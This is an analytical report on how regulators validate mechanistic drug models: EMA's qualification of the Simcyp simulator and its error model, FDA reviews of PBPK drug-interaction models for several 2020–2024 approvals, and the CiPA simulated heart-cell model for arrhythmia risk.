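
The first term, s², represents differences between studies that don't depend on study size. In the second term, b² is the variance between individuals' ratios and n is the number of people in the study. If b is 0.3, a study of 9 people has a sampling variance of 0.01 and a study of 36 people has a sampling variance of 0.0025, so the larger study carries more weight.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a broad range of possible values for the bias and scatter, then uses the data to narrow it. The result is a range of values with probabilities attached, called a credible interval.

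Certara's *Simcyp V19 Model-Based Bias and Uncertainty Analyses for AUC and Cmax* (2025) describes the final version. Certara began with 252 clinical studies and simulated each one at least ten times, with virtual subjects matched to the real ones. It dropped 32 studies, leaving 220, because their publications gave too little information about the average ratio or its spread.

For competitive inhibition, Simcyp's predictions were on average 5.8% too high, with a 95% credible interval from 1.9% to 10%. For mechanism-based inhibition, they were on average 4.2% too high, but the interval was −3.6% to 13%, so the true bias may be zero. The imprecision (s expressed as a percentage) was 18% for competitive inhibition and 25% for mechanism-based inhibition. Certara describes these figures as upper limits because s includes real differences between clinical studies that no simulator could predict.

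The tests excluded every interaction study that Certara had used to adjust a model parameter. But the drugs were not new, and Certara had developed their files over 20 years, often using other clinical studies. A company modelling a new drug for the first time may make less accurate predictions, and EMA's rules on data and refitting are partly meant to narrow that gap.

The pooling across enzymes is a bigger assumption. EMA's breakdown of the wider collection lists 93 studies on the enzyme CYP3A4/5 and only 17 on CYP2C8. It lists none for mechanism-based inhibition of CYP1A2, although the third context of use covers that enzyme. The reviewers tested a version of the error model in which bias and scatter could differ by enzyme. It predicted the data slightly better, but the improvement was well within what chance could produce, so they kept the simpler version. They defended the pooling by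 arguing that inhibition works in much the same way across these enzymes, and advised extra caution where clinical data are very limited. This argument relies on mechanism, so it would be much harder to make for a learned model whose internal workings nobody can compare across cases.

Certara also selected only studies in which the substrate's exposure had risen by more than 20%. This excluded trials that found no interaction, which are the most likely to reveal false alarms, and probably makes Simcyp's tendency to over-predict look smaller than it is. Over-prediction is the safer error for a patient at risk of an overdose.

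EMA has also paid for an independent check. The CONFIRMS Consortium's *Deliverable 3* (2025), a study plan, notes that nobody has systematically assessed this kind of meta-analysis for mechanistic models in drug development. The consortium plans at least 1,000 simulation runs, with between 4 and 200 validation studies, to see how often the method would wrongly declare a drug safe. One test concerns the assumption that bias and imprecision are the same for small and large interactions.

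### A worked example

Suppose Simcyp predicts that an inhibitor will raise a new drug's AUC to 1.5 times its normal value, and the drug is safe as long as the average AUC ratio stays below 2. A reviewer who looked only at the prediction would see a comfortable safety margin.

The error model turns that margin into a probability. For competitive inhibition, its best estimates are a bias of −0.057 on the logarithmic scale and a variance s² of 0.0321. The bias is negative because the true ratio tends to lie below the prediction.

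1. The corrected prediction is ln 1.5 − 0.057 = 0.349, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.42.
2. The limit is ln 2 = 0.693, so the gap is 0.344.
3. One standard deviation is √0.0321 = 0.179, so the limit lies 1.92 standard deviations above the corrected prediction.
4. A normal distribution has 2.7% of its area beyond that point.

For mechanism-based inhibition, the bias is −0.041 and the variance 0.0628, which puts the limit only 1.31 standard deviations away.

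| For a predicted ratio of 1.5 | Competitive | Mechanism-based |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected ratio | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 90% credible interval | 1.06 to 1.91 | 0.95 to 2.18 |
| Chance that the true average exceeds 2 | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Highest prediction with less than a 5% chance | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The intervals and the last row are Certara's published figures. The chances come from the best estimates of the bias and variance and ignore the uncertainty in those estimates. Ignoring it makes little difference. Intervals calculated the same way run from 1.06 to 1.90 and from 0.95 to 2.17, almost identical to Certara's.

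EMA gives 5% as an example of an acceptable risk but expects the company to justify its own threshold, taking into account the model risk as defined in ICH M15. At 5%, a predicted ratio of 1.5 would be acceptable for a competitive inhibitor but not for a mechanism-based one, a difference a reviewer would miss by looking at the ratio alone.

The calculation treats the limit of 2 as exact, although the safe range of a new drug is an estimate. It also does not assess the quality of the company's own model. If the laboratory measurements for this drug were poor, the true uncertainty could be larger than the platform's usual error. The CONFIRMS researchers treat uncertainty from the company's model as a separate source and want to find out whether it can be combined with the platform's error.

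### What EMA left out

The most important exclusion is variation between patients. The ratio of 1.5 is an average, and some patients will have a much larger increase. Simcyp simulates individuals, so it can predict the spread of ratios, but the meta-analysis found that the real spread was about twice the predicted spread for AUC ratios and about three times the predicted spread for peak concentrations. EMA said it excluded predictions of variability because of the size of this error.

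Suppose the true average ratio is exactly 1.5, and Simcyp predicts that individual ratios vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. About 3% of patients would then exceed a ratio of 2. If the real standard deviation is 0.30, about 17% would. A company could meet the 5% threshold for the average and still expose one patient in six to more than double the usual amount of the drug. EMA tells companies and assessors to consider this variability in the final decision, but they can't get a figure for it from the qualified simulator.

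EMA also excluded the technical verification of the software, including how Certara implemented the calculations and controlled their quality. Agreement with 220 clinical studies is good evidence that the code has no serious error in the calculations used for those studies, but weak evidence for the rest of the program. For that, companies depend on Certara's own quality system. *Qualification of the Simcyp platform* (Jamei, 2025) describes more than 6,000 test scenarios that Certara runs while developing each version, comparing the results with those of earlier versions.

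The remaining exclusions mostly reflect the limits of the data. The opinion doesn't cover enzymes outside the CYP family, drugs that increase the amount of an enzyme, or interactions that involve transporters, the proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes. Certara included some of these complex interactions in its first collection but removed them after comments from EMA's reviewers. The opinion also doesn't cover populations other than Caucasian adults. In response to Novartis, EMA added that it couldn't comment on people with particular genetic variants of the enzymes, because the published studies often left their participants' genetic status unclear.

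### Version 19 only

Certara releases a new version of Simcyp every year. EMA qualified version 19, and by October 2025 the company had reached version 24.

In the lifecycle management section of its opinion, EMA states that the qualified performance does not automatically extend to newer versions. A company using a newer version may not have to justify the assumptions and the error method again if it shows that the context of use, the collection of studies and the scope still match those for version 19. But it may need to rerun the error analysis and produce new figures. EMA did not say how close the new results must be to the old ones. In slides about its October 2025 workshop on mechanistic models, EMA acknowledged that "policy is lacking" on bridging between versions.

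Certara has proposed its own criterion. In *Assessing Cross-Version Simcyp Simulator Prediction Performance Using a Bioequivalence Framework*, Jamei, Brochot and colleagues (2026) borrow the test that regulators use to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original. They simulated the same 220 studies in versions 20 to 24 and compared the predicted AUC ratios with those of version 19. A new version passes if the 90% confidence interval for the comparison lies between 80% and 125%. All five versions passed easily, with average predicted ratios between 3.46 and 3.58, against 3.53 for version 19. Jamei and colleagues suggest treating every version that passes as qualified for the same contexts of use.

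The results are reassuring, but the criterion is too loose to use alone. If a future version predicted all ratios 15% lower than version 19 did, it would still be within the margin. When it predicted 1.5, version 19 would have predicted 1.76, and the chance that a competitive inhibitor pushed the true average above 2 would be about 15% instead of 3%. A test of averages can also miss changes that cancel out, such as higher predictions for one enzyme and lower ones for another. The test also compares new predictions with older ones, even though measured ratios are available for the same studies.

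Rerunning the error model on each version would avoid these problems. It would give the new bias and imprecision, which companies could then use in the calculation above. In his workshop slides, Jamei proposed that either Certara reruns the analysis once per version or each company does so within its own submission. The first option would avoid duplicate work, since the 220 studies are the same for everyone. Rerunning the model is worthwhile because errors can shift between versions. In Jamei's early comparison on 92 CYP3A4 studies, the average error grew from 2% in version 19 to 7% in version 24, while the typical size of an individual error hardly changed.

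Certara released version 25 in March 2026. Certara (2026) describes it as building on the EMA qualification, with more compounds and new support for transporter interactions, which the qualification excludes.

### Whether the effort pays

A company can get a model accepted without a qualified platform. At the October 2025 workshop, Neil Parrott of Roche, speaking for an industry group, described three routes. The most common is to defend the platform and the model together in each submission. *A pharma industry PBPK perspective on the EMA qualification framework* (Parrott, 2025) describes this route as resource-intensive, repetitive and "not very successful". Another route is to qualify the platform, which has been done only for Simcyp.

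Companies can also test a model jointly and publish the results. In one project, 25 scientists from 20 companies spent about five years testing predictions for rifampicin, an antibiotic that increases the amount of CYP3A enzyme. For simpler substrates, 91% of predicted AUC ratios met the project's criterion, compared with only 56% for more complex ones. According to EMA's slides, work by industry consortia does not automatically count as regulatory qualification.

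According to EMA (2026), some workshop participants doubted that a platform qualification is worthwhile for developers. They argued that modelling methods are too diverse to fit one set of requirements and that drug programmes keep changing while the procedure runs. Other panellists replied that a qualification settles the fundamentals, so later discussions can focus on what is new about a drug. They expected the next procedures to be shorter and more lenient, and recommended asking EMA for advice before applying. They also mentioned an ethical benefit, since fewer people would have to take part in unnecessary studies.

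The replies are most convincing for standard questions that many companies ask about many drugs, such as interactions through CYP enzymes, because one error analysis can serve hundreds of submissions. The replies are less convincing for models of a particular disease, which modellers usually tailor to one treatment. Panellists acknowledged that EMA's procedure is meant for models used across many drugs, and some proposed qualifying only the parts of a model that others can reuse.

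Certara's customers will also benefit less from the qualification if each company has to prove that its version of the simulator matches version 19, because they will then repeat much of the work that the qualification was meant to spare them. The workshop report still described the impact of the first qualification as emerging.

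## Drug-interaction models that FDA reviewers accepted, limited or refused

Most companies that send the FDA a drug-interaction model build it in Simcyp, and reviewers judge the model as part of the drug's application. In *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review*, Li, Sun and Zhang surveyed the reviews of the 245 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024. They searched the published review documents for "PBPK" and "physiologically based pharmacokinetic", checked the hits by hand, and found PBPK models in 65 applications (26.5%).

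The survey describes the models as "pivotal evidence", but some of the 65 may have carried little weight, because a keyword search finds any review that discusses a model. The companies used the models 116 times, 95 of them to predict drug interactions. Only 7% of uses concerned patients with liver or kidney disease, and under 3% concerned doses for children. The share of new drugs with a model stayed above 20% from 2020 to 2023 and fell to 12% in 2024.

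For 2024, the researchers also sorted the models into three classes by the reviewers' conclusions. A model was "adequate" if it achieved its purpose and directly supported a decision, such as skipping a trial or wording a label. It was "adequate with limitations" if reviewers accepted it with explicit caveats, and "inadequate" if its flaws led them to reject it for its intended purpose. One model was adequate, three were adequate with limitations and two were inadequate.

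The researchers devised the classes and applied them to whole submissions, but the FDA reviewers decided each question separately, as five of the six cases illustrate.

| Drug | Survey's class | Accepted for | Not accepted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seladelpar | Adequate | Effect of enzyme inhibitors on the drug | Transporter interactions |
| Deuruxolitinib | Adequate with limitations | Effect of enzyme inhibitors and inducers on the drug | No refusal reported |
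| Vorasidenib | Adequate with limitations | Effect of other drugs on it | Its effect on several other drugs |
| Acoramidis | Inadequate | Nothing reported | Its effect on CYP2C9 substrates; effect of inducers on it |
| Inavolisib | Inadequate | Nothing reported | Its effect on CYP3A substrates |

### Seladelpar: enzymes but not transporters

Seladelpar treats primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease. The body breaks the drug down mainly with the enzyme CYP2C9. The company's model predicted that sulphaphenazole, a strong CYP2C9 inhibitor, would raise seladelpar's AUC 3.7-fold. It predicted no important effect from strong inhibitors of the enzymes CYP3A and CYP2C8.

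The company had no trials with strong inhibitors of CYP3A or CYP2C8, so reviewers relied on a sensitivity analysis, which sets uncertain model inputs to extreme values. The predicted AUC rose at most 1.84-fold for CYP3A and 1.95-fold for CYP2C8, just under the twofold limit for clinical concern. If 1.95 were the model's best prediction, EMA's error figures for competitive inhibition, which came out a year after the approval, would imply about a one in three chance that the true average increase exceeded twofold. The real chance was lower because 1.95 was a worst case, but a reviewer can't tell how much lower from a fixed cut-off.

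The model predicted transporter interactions poorly. When volunteers took seladelpar with probenecid, a gout medicine that blocks some transporters, seladelpar's AUC doubled and its peak concentration rose 4.69-fold. The model had predicted ratios of 1.04 and 1.09, or almost no interaction. It also underestimated the effect of cyclosporine. Reviewers called the transporter part scientifically incomplete but accepted the model for enzyme interactions.

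The reviewers' decision is defensible because the company had measured both transporter interactions and did not need the model for them. In its August 2024 label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, Gilead reports the probenecid and cyclosporine results as measurements and the sulphaphenazole result as a prediction, and tells doctors to avoid using strong CYP2C9 inhibitors with the drug.

The FDA first accepted this kind of modelling in 2013, for the cancer drug ibrutinib, whose label included 24 claims based on simulation instead of trials. Transporter models are generally less mature than enzyme models. *Innovative Approaches to Optimize Clinical Transporter Drug–Drug Interaction Studies* attributes the lag partly to transporters' complex kinetics and partly to the difficulty of measuring how much of each transporter the body contains.

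Li and colleagues attribute the favorable verdict on seladelpar's model to a clinical study with a strong CYP2C9 inhibitor. The drug's label contradicts this, because it gives that interaction only as a prediction. According to EMA's *Assessment report* on the drug, the company checked the model against a study with fluconazole, a moderate inhibitor of CYP2C9 and CYP3A4, and then refined it to match a study with carbamazepine. The company therefore extrapolated from a moderate inhibitor to a strong one. EMA's opinion on Simcyp covers only extrapolation from stronger inhibitors to weaker ones, where an error in the enzyme's share of clearance matters less.

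FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* of January 2026 changed the advice on strong CYP2C9 inhibitors after 17 months. It tells doctors to monitor patients who take one with seladelpar, instead of avoiding the combination, and no longer contains the 3.7-fold prediction. It also lists OATP1B1 and OATP1B3 among the transporters that carry seladelpar, although the first label had ruled out both. The first label's warning about all inhibitors of the transporter OAT3 now covers only probenecid.

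*NDA 217899/S-002 Supplement Approval*, FDA's letter approving the changes, bases the new interaction advice on three laboratory studies, one PBPK study and one population model. It lists no new interaction trial. Neither the letter nor the label explains why the advice on CYP2C9 changed. Adding the missing transporters may have changed the estimate of how much the enzyme contributes. If so, the enzyme part of the first model had been compensating for some of the error in the transporter part, even though reviewers had judged the two parts separately.

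### Deuruxolitinib: the laboratory had the wrong enzyme

Deuruxolitinib treats alopecia areata, a disease that causes hair loss. Laboratory tests indicated that CYP3A4 was responsible for about 87% of its breakdown. The simplified formula for the AUC ratio shows what that would mean. If another drug shut CYP3A4 down completely, the AUC would rise by a factor of

1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

The company then gave volunteers deuruxolitinib with itraconazole, a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. The AUC rose by a factor of only 1.27.

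The company cut CYP3A4's share to 21% and raised CYP2C9's to 76%. The 21% follows almost directly from the trial, since 1/(1 − 0.21) is 1.27. With these shares, the model predicted that a strong CYP2C9 inhibitor would triple exposure. Reviewers accepted the model as a guide to dosing, including for people whose genes give them little working CYP2C9. The FDA-approved label forbids combining the drug with moderate or strong CYP2C9 inhibitors.

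The second number is less certain. The itraconazole trial shows that something other than CYP3A4 clears about 79% of the drug, but it can't separate CYP2C9's share from that of CYP2C19, a related enzyme. Growth and death in the bioreactor posed the same problem. The company assumed, without direct confirmation, that CYP2C19 plays no part. If CYP2C19 handled 20 of the 76 percentage points attributed to CYP2C9, the itraconazole result would be the same, but the largest possible effect of a CYP2C9 inhibitor would fall from 4.2-fold to 2.3-fold.

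The refitted model also gave doubled exposure in people with little working CYP2C9. This result doesn't show which split is correct, because either could produce a doubling, depending on how much enzyme activity these people retain. The model used one fixed value for that activity in all of them.

### Vorasidenib: accepted in one direction

For vorasidenib, a brain tumour drug, the company used the model to predict both how other drugs would affect it and how it would affect them. Reviewers accepted the predictions of other drugs' effects on vorasidenib. The model predicted that fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that strongly inhibits the enzyme CYP1A2, would raise vorasidenib exposure tenfold, and that moderate inducers, which increase the amount of the enzyme, would lower it by about 40%.

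A prediction of a tenfold rise is necessarily imprecise. It implies that CYP1A2 clears at least 90% of the drug, and if the true share were 88%, the rise could not exceed 8.3-fold. But doctors should avoid the combination whether the rise is tenfold or 8.3-fold, so the model did not need to be more precise.

Reviewers did not accept the model's predictions of how vorasidenib lowers the levels of other drugs by increasing the enzymes CYP3A4 and CYP2C8. The model's estimates of these increases came from laboratory tests whose results translate poorly to people. The company had adjusted one estimate, the maximum effect on CYP3A4, to fit clinical data, but reviewers did not think this validated predictions for untested situations. The label therefore includes a warning that an interaction can't be ruled out.

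The model also failed for bupropion, a drug that the enzyme CYP2B6 breaks down, because Simcyp's own file for bupropion had not been validated. A company that builds on a commercial platform also has to check the parts it did not build.

### Two models that reviewers refused

Acoramidis treats a heart disease caused by a misfolded protein. The company wanted to use its model instead of a trial to show how the drug affects medicines that the enzyme CYP2C9 clears, such as the blood thinner warfarin. The prediction depended on how strongly acoramidis inhibits the enzyme, measured by a constant called Ki, and the only Ki value came from a laboratory test.

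With that value, the predicted AUC ratio was above 2, a moderate interaction, but with a Ki ten times lower it was above 5, a strong one. A tenfold change is more than the minor adjustment the survey describes, but the company had no clinical data to rule it out. Reviewers recommended a trial, which EMA's opinion on Simcyp would also have required.

Reviewers also rejected the company's predictions of how inducers would affect acoramidis. The company had assumed that two enzymes respond to an inducer in the same way as a related enzyme. It had also used one clearance value for single doses and another for repeated doses, without a mechanism to explain the difference.

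Inavolisib, a breast cancer drug, both disables the enzyme CYP3A and causes the body to make more of it, so the company had to predict the net effect. Its laboratory data came from the liver cells of three donors, and the drug had crystallised at high concentrations. The company used the results from one donor without giving a biological reason for the choice.

To validate the model, the company compared its predictions with clinical data on palbociclib, another cancer drug. Several pathways clear palbociclib, so it responds weakly to changes in CYP3A. The reviewers simulated the strongest induction, enough to halve the AUC of the sensitive substrate midazolam, and the predicted level of palbociclib hardly changed, so the model would have matched the palbociclib data whether or not it predicted induction correctly. The reviewers asked for clinical studies.

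A reviewer deliberately puts the suspected error into the model and checks whether the validation test detects it. This method takes little effort and needs no new data.

### Why verdicts differ within one model

The effect of other drugs on a new drug depends mainly on which enzymes clear the new drug, while its effect on them depends on how strongly it blocks or induces each enzyme. A company measures these properties in different experiments, so it can have excellent data on one and poor data on the other.

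FDA reviewers accepted a model of asciminib, a leukaemia drug, for predicting its effects on other drugs. They did not fully accept it for predicting other drugs' effects on asciminib, because the body clears asciminib by several complex routes. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Simulations in Lieu of Clinical Pharmacology Studies* estimates that the model still replaced at least ten clinical studies. Developers sometimes limit a model's use themselves. *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling to assess metabolic drug–drug interaction risks* presents a model of the blood cancer drug fedratinib as adequate for predicting its effects on substrates of three enzymes but not of two others.

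### Does refitting weaken the claim to mechanism?

Li and colleagues describe the new values for each enzyme's share of deuruxolitinib's metabolism as an empirical calibration that leaves the conflict with laboratory results unexplained. They conclude that the model is better at describing existing data than at predicting new situations.

The criticism is partly right. If the laboratory tests were so wrong about CYP3A4, a reviewer should trust the other values from those tests less. But an enzyme's share of clearance is a real quantity, and a trial in people measures it more directly than a test on liver extracts does. Correcting that share with trial data can make the mechanistic part of the model more accurate. EMA's opinion on Simcyp allows this kind of refit for the same reason.

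Acoramidis's two clearance values are harder to defend. Clearance can change with repeated dosing, but the company proposed no reason why it would here, so the model gives no basis for choosing between the values for a new dosing schedule. A refitted constant keeps its mechanistic meaning if one value works in all the conditions the model covers and the model then predicts data not used in the fit. As far as the survey reports, deuruxolitinib's CYP3A4 share meets the first requirement, but there is little evidence on the second.

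At EMA's October 2025 workshop on mechanistic models, European regulators and modellers debated a related rule, which would require companies to show, before fitting a model, that their data can determine each parameter. Opponents said this would stifle innovation, especially for large models of disease biology, where some parameters can never be determined. According to EMA, the emerging consensus was that reports should disclose which parameters the data can't determine and how this affects the predictions. For deuruxolitinib, that would mean reporting the CYP2C9 prediction under several assumed splits between CYP2C9 and CYP2C19.

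### Uncertainty in European submissions

The CONFIRMS researchers, who are testing EMA's error method for Simcyp, told the same workshop that such reporting is uncommon. They had screened EMA's public assessment reports and its letters of scientific advice to companies. In 65% of procedures with mechanistic models, the documents dealt with uncertainty only briefly, and the researchers considered the methods adequate in 46% of these cases. This means that about 35% of all the procedures treated uncertainty both briefly and less than adequately.

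The workshop report does not give the number of procedures or define "adequate". Public assessment reports are also summaries, so a company may have done more than they record. Workshop participants urged EMA to publish more about how it assesses models and cited the FDA's comparatively open reviews as an example.

They did not expect one method to suit every model. A Bayesian analysis like the one for Simcyp needs a rich collection of studies. For complex cases with little clinical data, they considered worst-case analysis a pragmatic choice. Seladelpar's reviewers had relied on a similar approach.

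### What a survey of approved drugs misses

The American survey covers only FDA-approved drugs. It can include rejected models, because a drug can win approval on other evidence, as acoramidis and inavolisib did. But it leaves out drugs that failed or were abandoned, and models that companies dropped before submission, perhaps after discouraging advice. The share of acceptable models among all models that companies build is therefore probably lower than the survey suggests. The survey's six reviews from 2024 are also too few to support a reliable acceptance rate.

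The survey also stops at first approval, so it would not capture a later change like the one to seladelpar's label. When a prediction replaces a trial, no one collects the trial data that would have tested it. Refused models are easier to check because the company often has to run the trial. Regulators could compare those results with the refused predictions to see how often reviewers refused a model that was right.

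## The simulated heart cell used to judge the risk of arrhythmia

FDA scientists and their partners checked one model's predictions without new trials by testing it on old drugs whose dangers doctors already knew. The model simulates a single human heart cell and estimates whether a drug is likely to cause torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. It is part of the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an international project that began in 2013.

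The model is a hybrid with two stages. Differential equations for the cell's electric currents produce a number, and a classifier fitted to drugs of known risk uses that number to rate a drug as low, intermediate or high risk.

### Why the older test rejected safe drugs

Between 1997 and 2001, at least four drugs left the market because of torsade, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (2026). Researchers later traced the problem to hERG, a channel that lets potassium flow out of a heart cell so the cell can recover after each beat. Blocking hERG delays the recovery, and an electrocardiogram shows the delay as a longer QT interval.

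ICH responded in 2005 with two guidelines. Under S7B, companies test whether a drug blocks hERG in cells and whether it lengthens the QT interval in animals. Under E14, they measure the QT interval in people, usually in a "thorough QT study" designed to rule out an average increase of 10 milliseconds. No new drug left the market because of delayed recovery from then until at least 2021.

The tests also flagged safe drugs. Torsade can start when calcium or sodium flows back into a cell that has not yet recovered and raises its voltage again, which is called an early afterdepolarisation. A drug that blocks hERG but also blocks these inward currents may lengthen the QT interval without causing early afterdepolarisations. Verapamil, a heart medicine, blocks hERG but does not cause torsade. In CiPA's measurements, it also blocked 86% of the calcium current at 12 times its therapeutic concentration.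 Dofetilide, a high-risk drug, blocked about 1% of that current at three times its therapeutic concentration, a difference that a test of hERG alone cannot detect.

Chang, Dutta and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Quantification Reveals the Importance of Data Variability and Experimental Design Considerations*, point out that ICH intended a positive result to lead to closer monitoring in late trials. Companies often dropped the drug instead, and nobody knows how many of the dropped drugs were safe.

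### From channel measurements to a risk class

The first step takes place in the laboratory. Staff use cells engineered to carry one type of human channel and measure the current through it with and without the drug. They repeat this at several concentrations and fit a curve:

block = Dʰ / (Dʰ + IC50ʰ)

D is the drug's concentration, IC50 is the concentration that blocks half the current, and h sets the steepness of the curve. For verapamil's block of the calcium channel, IC50 is about 202 nanomolar and h is 1.1. The therapeutic concentration is about 81 nanomolar, where the curve gives 27% block. At four times that concentration, it gives 63%.

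The model describes hERG in more detail, with five parameters, because drugs differ in how fast they leave the channel and whether they get trapped when it closes.

The second step is the cell model, which CiPA's developers adapted from an established model of a human heart cell, called O'Hara–Rudy. The voltage V across the cell's membrane follows

C · dV/dt = −(sum of all currents)

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The drug weakens each current by the measured block. The developers had also adjusted the strengths of several currents to match recordings from human heart cells, so the mechanistic part contains fitted constants too. The computer simulates 1,000 beats, two seconds apart, at each drug concentration.

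The third step reduces the simulation to one number, qNet, which is the net charge that six currents carry during a beat:

qNet = ∫ (I_Kr + I_Ks + I_K1 + I_to + I_CaL + I_NaL) dt

The first four are potassium currents, which flow outwards and count as positive; I_Kr is the hERG current. The last two, calcium and late sodium, flow inwards and count as negative. A low qNet means the inward currents have grown relative to the outward ones and the cell is closer to an early afterdepolarisation. Counting afterdepolarisations would not have worked, because many high-risk drugs produced none in the simulations at therapeutic concentrations.

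The formula for qNet has no fitted weights, but the developers chose it using data. Dutta and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization of an In silico Cardiac Cell Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Assessment*, compared qNet with other measures on 12 drugs and found that it classified all 12 correctly at every concentration from the therapeutic one upwards. A measure chosen this way may have performed best partly by luck, which is one reason the later test on new drugs mattered.

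In the last step, the classifier averages qNet over one to four times the therapeutic concentration and compares the average with two thresholds. A drug is high-risk if its average is below 0.0579 microcoulombs per microfarad, low-risk if it is above 0.0689, and intermediate if it is in between. The thresholds come from an ordinal logistic regression, a standard method for ranked classes. The regression has one input and three classes, so it needs only three fitted numbers, and a reviewer can check the whole learned stage by hand.

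### Carrying measurement error through to the class

Laboratory measurements vary from cell to cell, and a small error in IC50 could move a drug across a threshold. Chang and colleagues therefore replaced each fitted value with 2,000 plausible ones. For hERG, they drew cells at random from the experiment, with repeats allowed, and refitted the parameters each time. For the other currents, they used a Bayesian method to generate pairs of IC50 and h consistent with the data. They ran the cell model 2,000 times for each drug, once with each set of values. The share of results in each class is the estimated probability that the drug belongs to that class.

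The researchers tested the classifier on each drug after training it on the other 11. It put two drugs in the wrong class at the therapeutic concentration when it used single best values, but with the 2,000 samples, the most probable class was right for all 12.

The method also showed where the laboratory data were too limited for precise predictions. The highest dofetilide concentration tested, three times the therapeutic one, blocked at most about 12% of the late sodium current. The data therefore hardly constrained the IC50, and the predicted block at ten times the therapeutic concentration could be anywhere from 0 to 83%. Above ten times, qNet no longer separated the classes clearly, so the final score covers concentrations only up to four times the therapeutic one.

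Some parameters remained very uncertain without harming the result. Estimates of two of the hERG constants often ranged over several orders of magnitude, but the result depended mostly on their ratio, which the data constrained well.

### Testing the model on 16 more drugs

A team of cardiologists and electrophysiologists had sorted 28 drugs into the three risk classes and set 16 of them aside. An FDA advisory committee endorsed the approach in March 2017, pending validation, according to the FDA. The developers froze the model, the score and the thresholds, and CiPA's steering committee agreed on the performance measures and the required levels. The laboratories finished measuring the 16 drugs only after training had ended.

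*Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) reports results for two sets of laboratory data. Staff made all the measurements in the first set by hand. In the second, a machine measured every current except hERG, and the thresholds came from training data collected the same way.

| Measure (95% interval) | Manual data | Partly automated data |
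|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a high- or intermediate-risk drug above a low-risk one | 0.89 (0.84–0.95) | 0.98 (0.93–1) |
| Chance of ranking a high-risk drug above the others | 1 (0.92–1) | 0.94 (0.88–0.98) |
| High- and intermediate-risk drugs kept out of the low class | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Low-risk drugs placed in the low class | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average error, in classes | 0.197 | 0.258 |

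The counts follow from the likelihood ratios in the paper. For the manual data, the model flagged 10 of 11 riskier drugs and 1 of 5 low-risk drugs, and (10/11)/(1/5) gives the reported ratio of 4.5. For the other set, the reported ratio is about 800,000 because the model flagged no low-risk drugs, so the calculation divides by almost zero.

The model met the minimum level on every measure. Of the 16 results, ten were "excellent", four "good" and two "minimally acceptable". Li, Ridder and colleagues concede that these levels were arbitrary.

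Three drugs were clearly misclassified with one data set and classified correctly with the other. Metoprolol, a low-risk drug, was classified as intermediate-risk with the manual data, which showed much less block of the late sodium current. With the partly automated data, the high-risk drug disopyramide was rated too safe and the intermediate-risk drug domperidone too dangerous. The late sodium measurements differed systematically, with the manual data giving a higher IC50 for 25 of the 28 drugs. The two laboratories had used different chemicals to enhance that current. Laboratory error is a plausible explanation, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the misclassifications. Both sets share the same hERG data, so comparing them can't reveal an error in those data.

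### Few drugs and uncertain labels

The intervals in the table are too narrow for judging new drugs. Li, Ridder and colleagues calculated them by resampling each drug's score, which captures measurement error but not the uncertainty from which 16 drugs the experts happened to pick. CiPA's main purpose is to clear safe drugs, but the test included only five of them. If a model classifies four of the five correctly, a standard binomial interval for its true success rate is 28% to 99%.

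Li, Mirams and colleagues (2019) reply in the white paper *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models* that mechanistic models draw on extensive biological knowledge, so their reliability depends more on a strict test than on a large data set. This is a good reason to doubt that the model is overfitted, especially since the classifier has only three fitted numbers, but it does not make the success rate any more certain.

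The 16 drugs also can't be used as an unseen test again, because their data are now public. The white paper proposes assembling a new list and keeping it secret. That would require deciding who holds the test data, an issue that Europe's draft rules for machine-learned models in drug manufacturing also address.

The risk labels are another weak point, because torsade is rare and patients who develop it often have other illnesses or take other drugs. There is no agreed classification of drugs by risk, and existing ones sometimes contradict each other. CiPA's experts relied on published studies, reports of side effects to the FDA and their own judgement. They rated terfenadine and cisapride as intermediate, although both had left the market because of torsade. That rating is defensible, since a withdrawal also depends on a drug's benefits and on the alternatives. Only five drugs are labelled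 low-risk, so one wrong label among them changes the measured success rate on safe drugs by 20 percentage points. The white paper recommends building a larger set of drugs with agreed labels.

### Does the cell model add anything?

A simpler method might work as well as the simulated cell. *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric in Discerning Torsades De Pointes* uses the same 28 drugs to examine a score calculated without a cell model, as the block of outward currents minus the block of inward currents. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Ventricular Myocyte Model-Derived Metrics for Proarrhythmic Risk Assessment* describes cell models as complex transformations of the channel measurements that may help a linear classifier. If the transformation is nearly linear at therapeutic concentrations, a weighted sum of the measurements would contain much the same information.

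Li, Ridder and colleagues compared several methods on all 28 drugs, leaving out one drug at a time. With the manual data, qNet's average error was 0.158 classes, against 0.305 for an older measure, the length of the cell's electrical signal. Simple scores based only on IC50 values also did worse than qNet. But the developers had chosen qNet using 12 of these drugs, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

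Another advantage of the cell model is that scientists can check it against experiments as well as risk labels, because it predicts the shape of the electrical signal and how hERG block develops over time. These checks matter most for a drug unlike any of the 28.

### What ICH asks of such models

In 2022, ICH added questions and answers to E14 and S7B that set out six principles for any model that predicts arrhythmia, whether it uses a computer, stem cells or animals:

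1. It predicts a defined outcome that suits its context of use. Torsade and a long QT interval are different outcomes.
2. The developer discloses the whole algorithm, so that others can repeat the development with the same data.
3. The developer defines where the model applies, including the laboratory methods and the mechanisms of arrhythmia it covers.
4. The developer fixes the analysis plan and criteria in advance and uses no drug for both training and validation.
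5. The model has a mechanistic interpretation.
6. The developer carries uncertainty in the inputs through to the predicted risk.

The first five principles adapt ones that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 2004 for models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. The white paper added the sixth. Under the fifth, Li, Mirams and colleagues accept even simple statistical models with no simulated cell, if the models weigh inward against outward currents. They do not accept an algorithm that searches blindly through many measurements.

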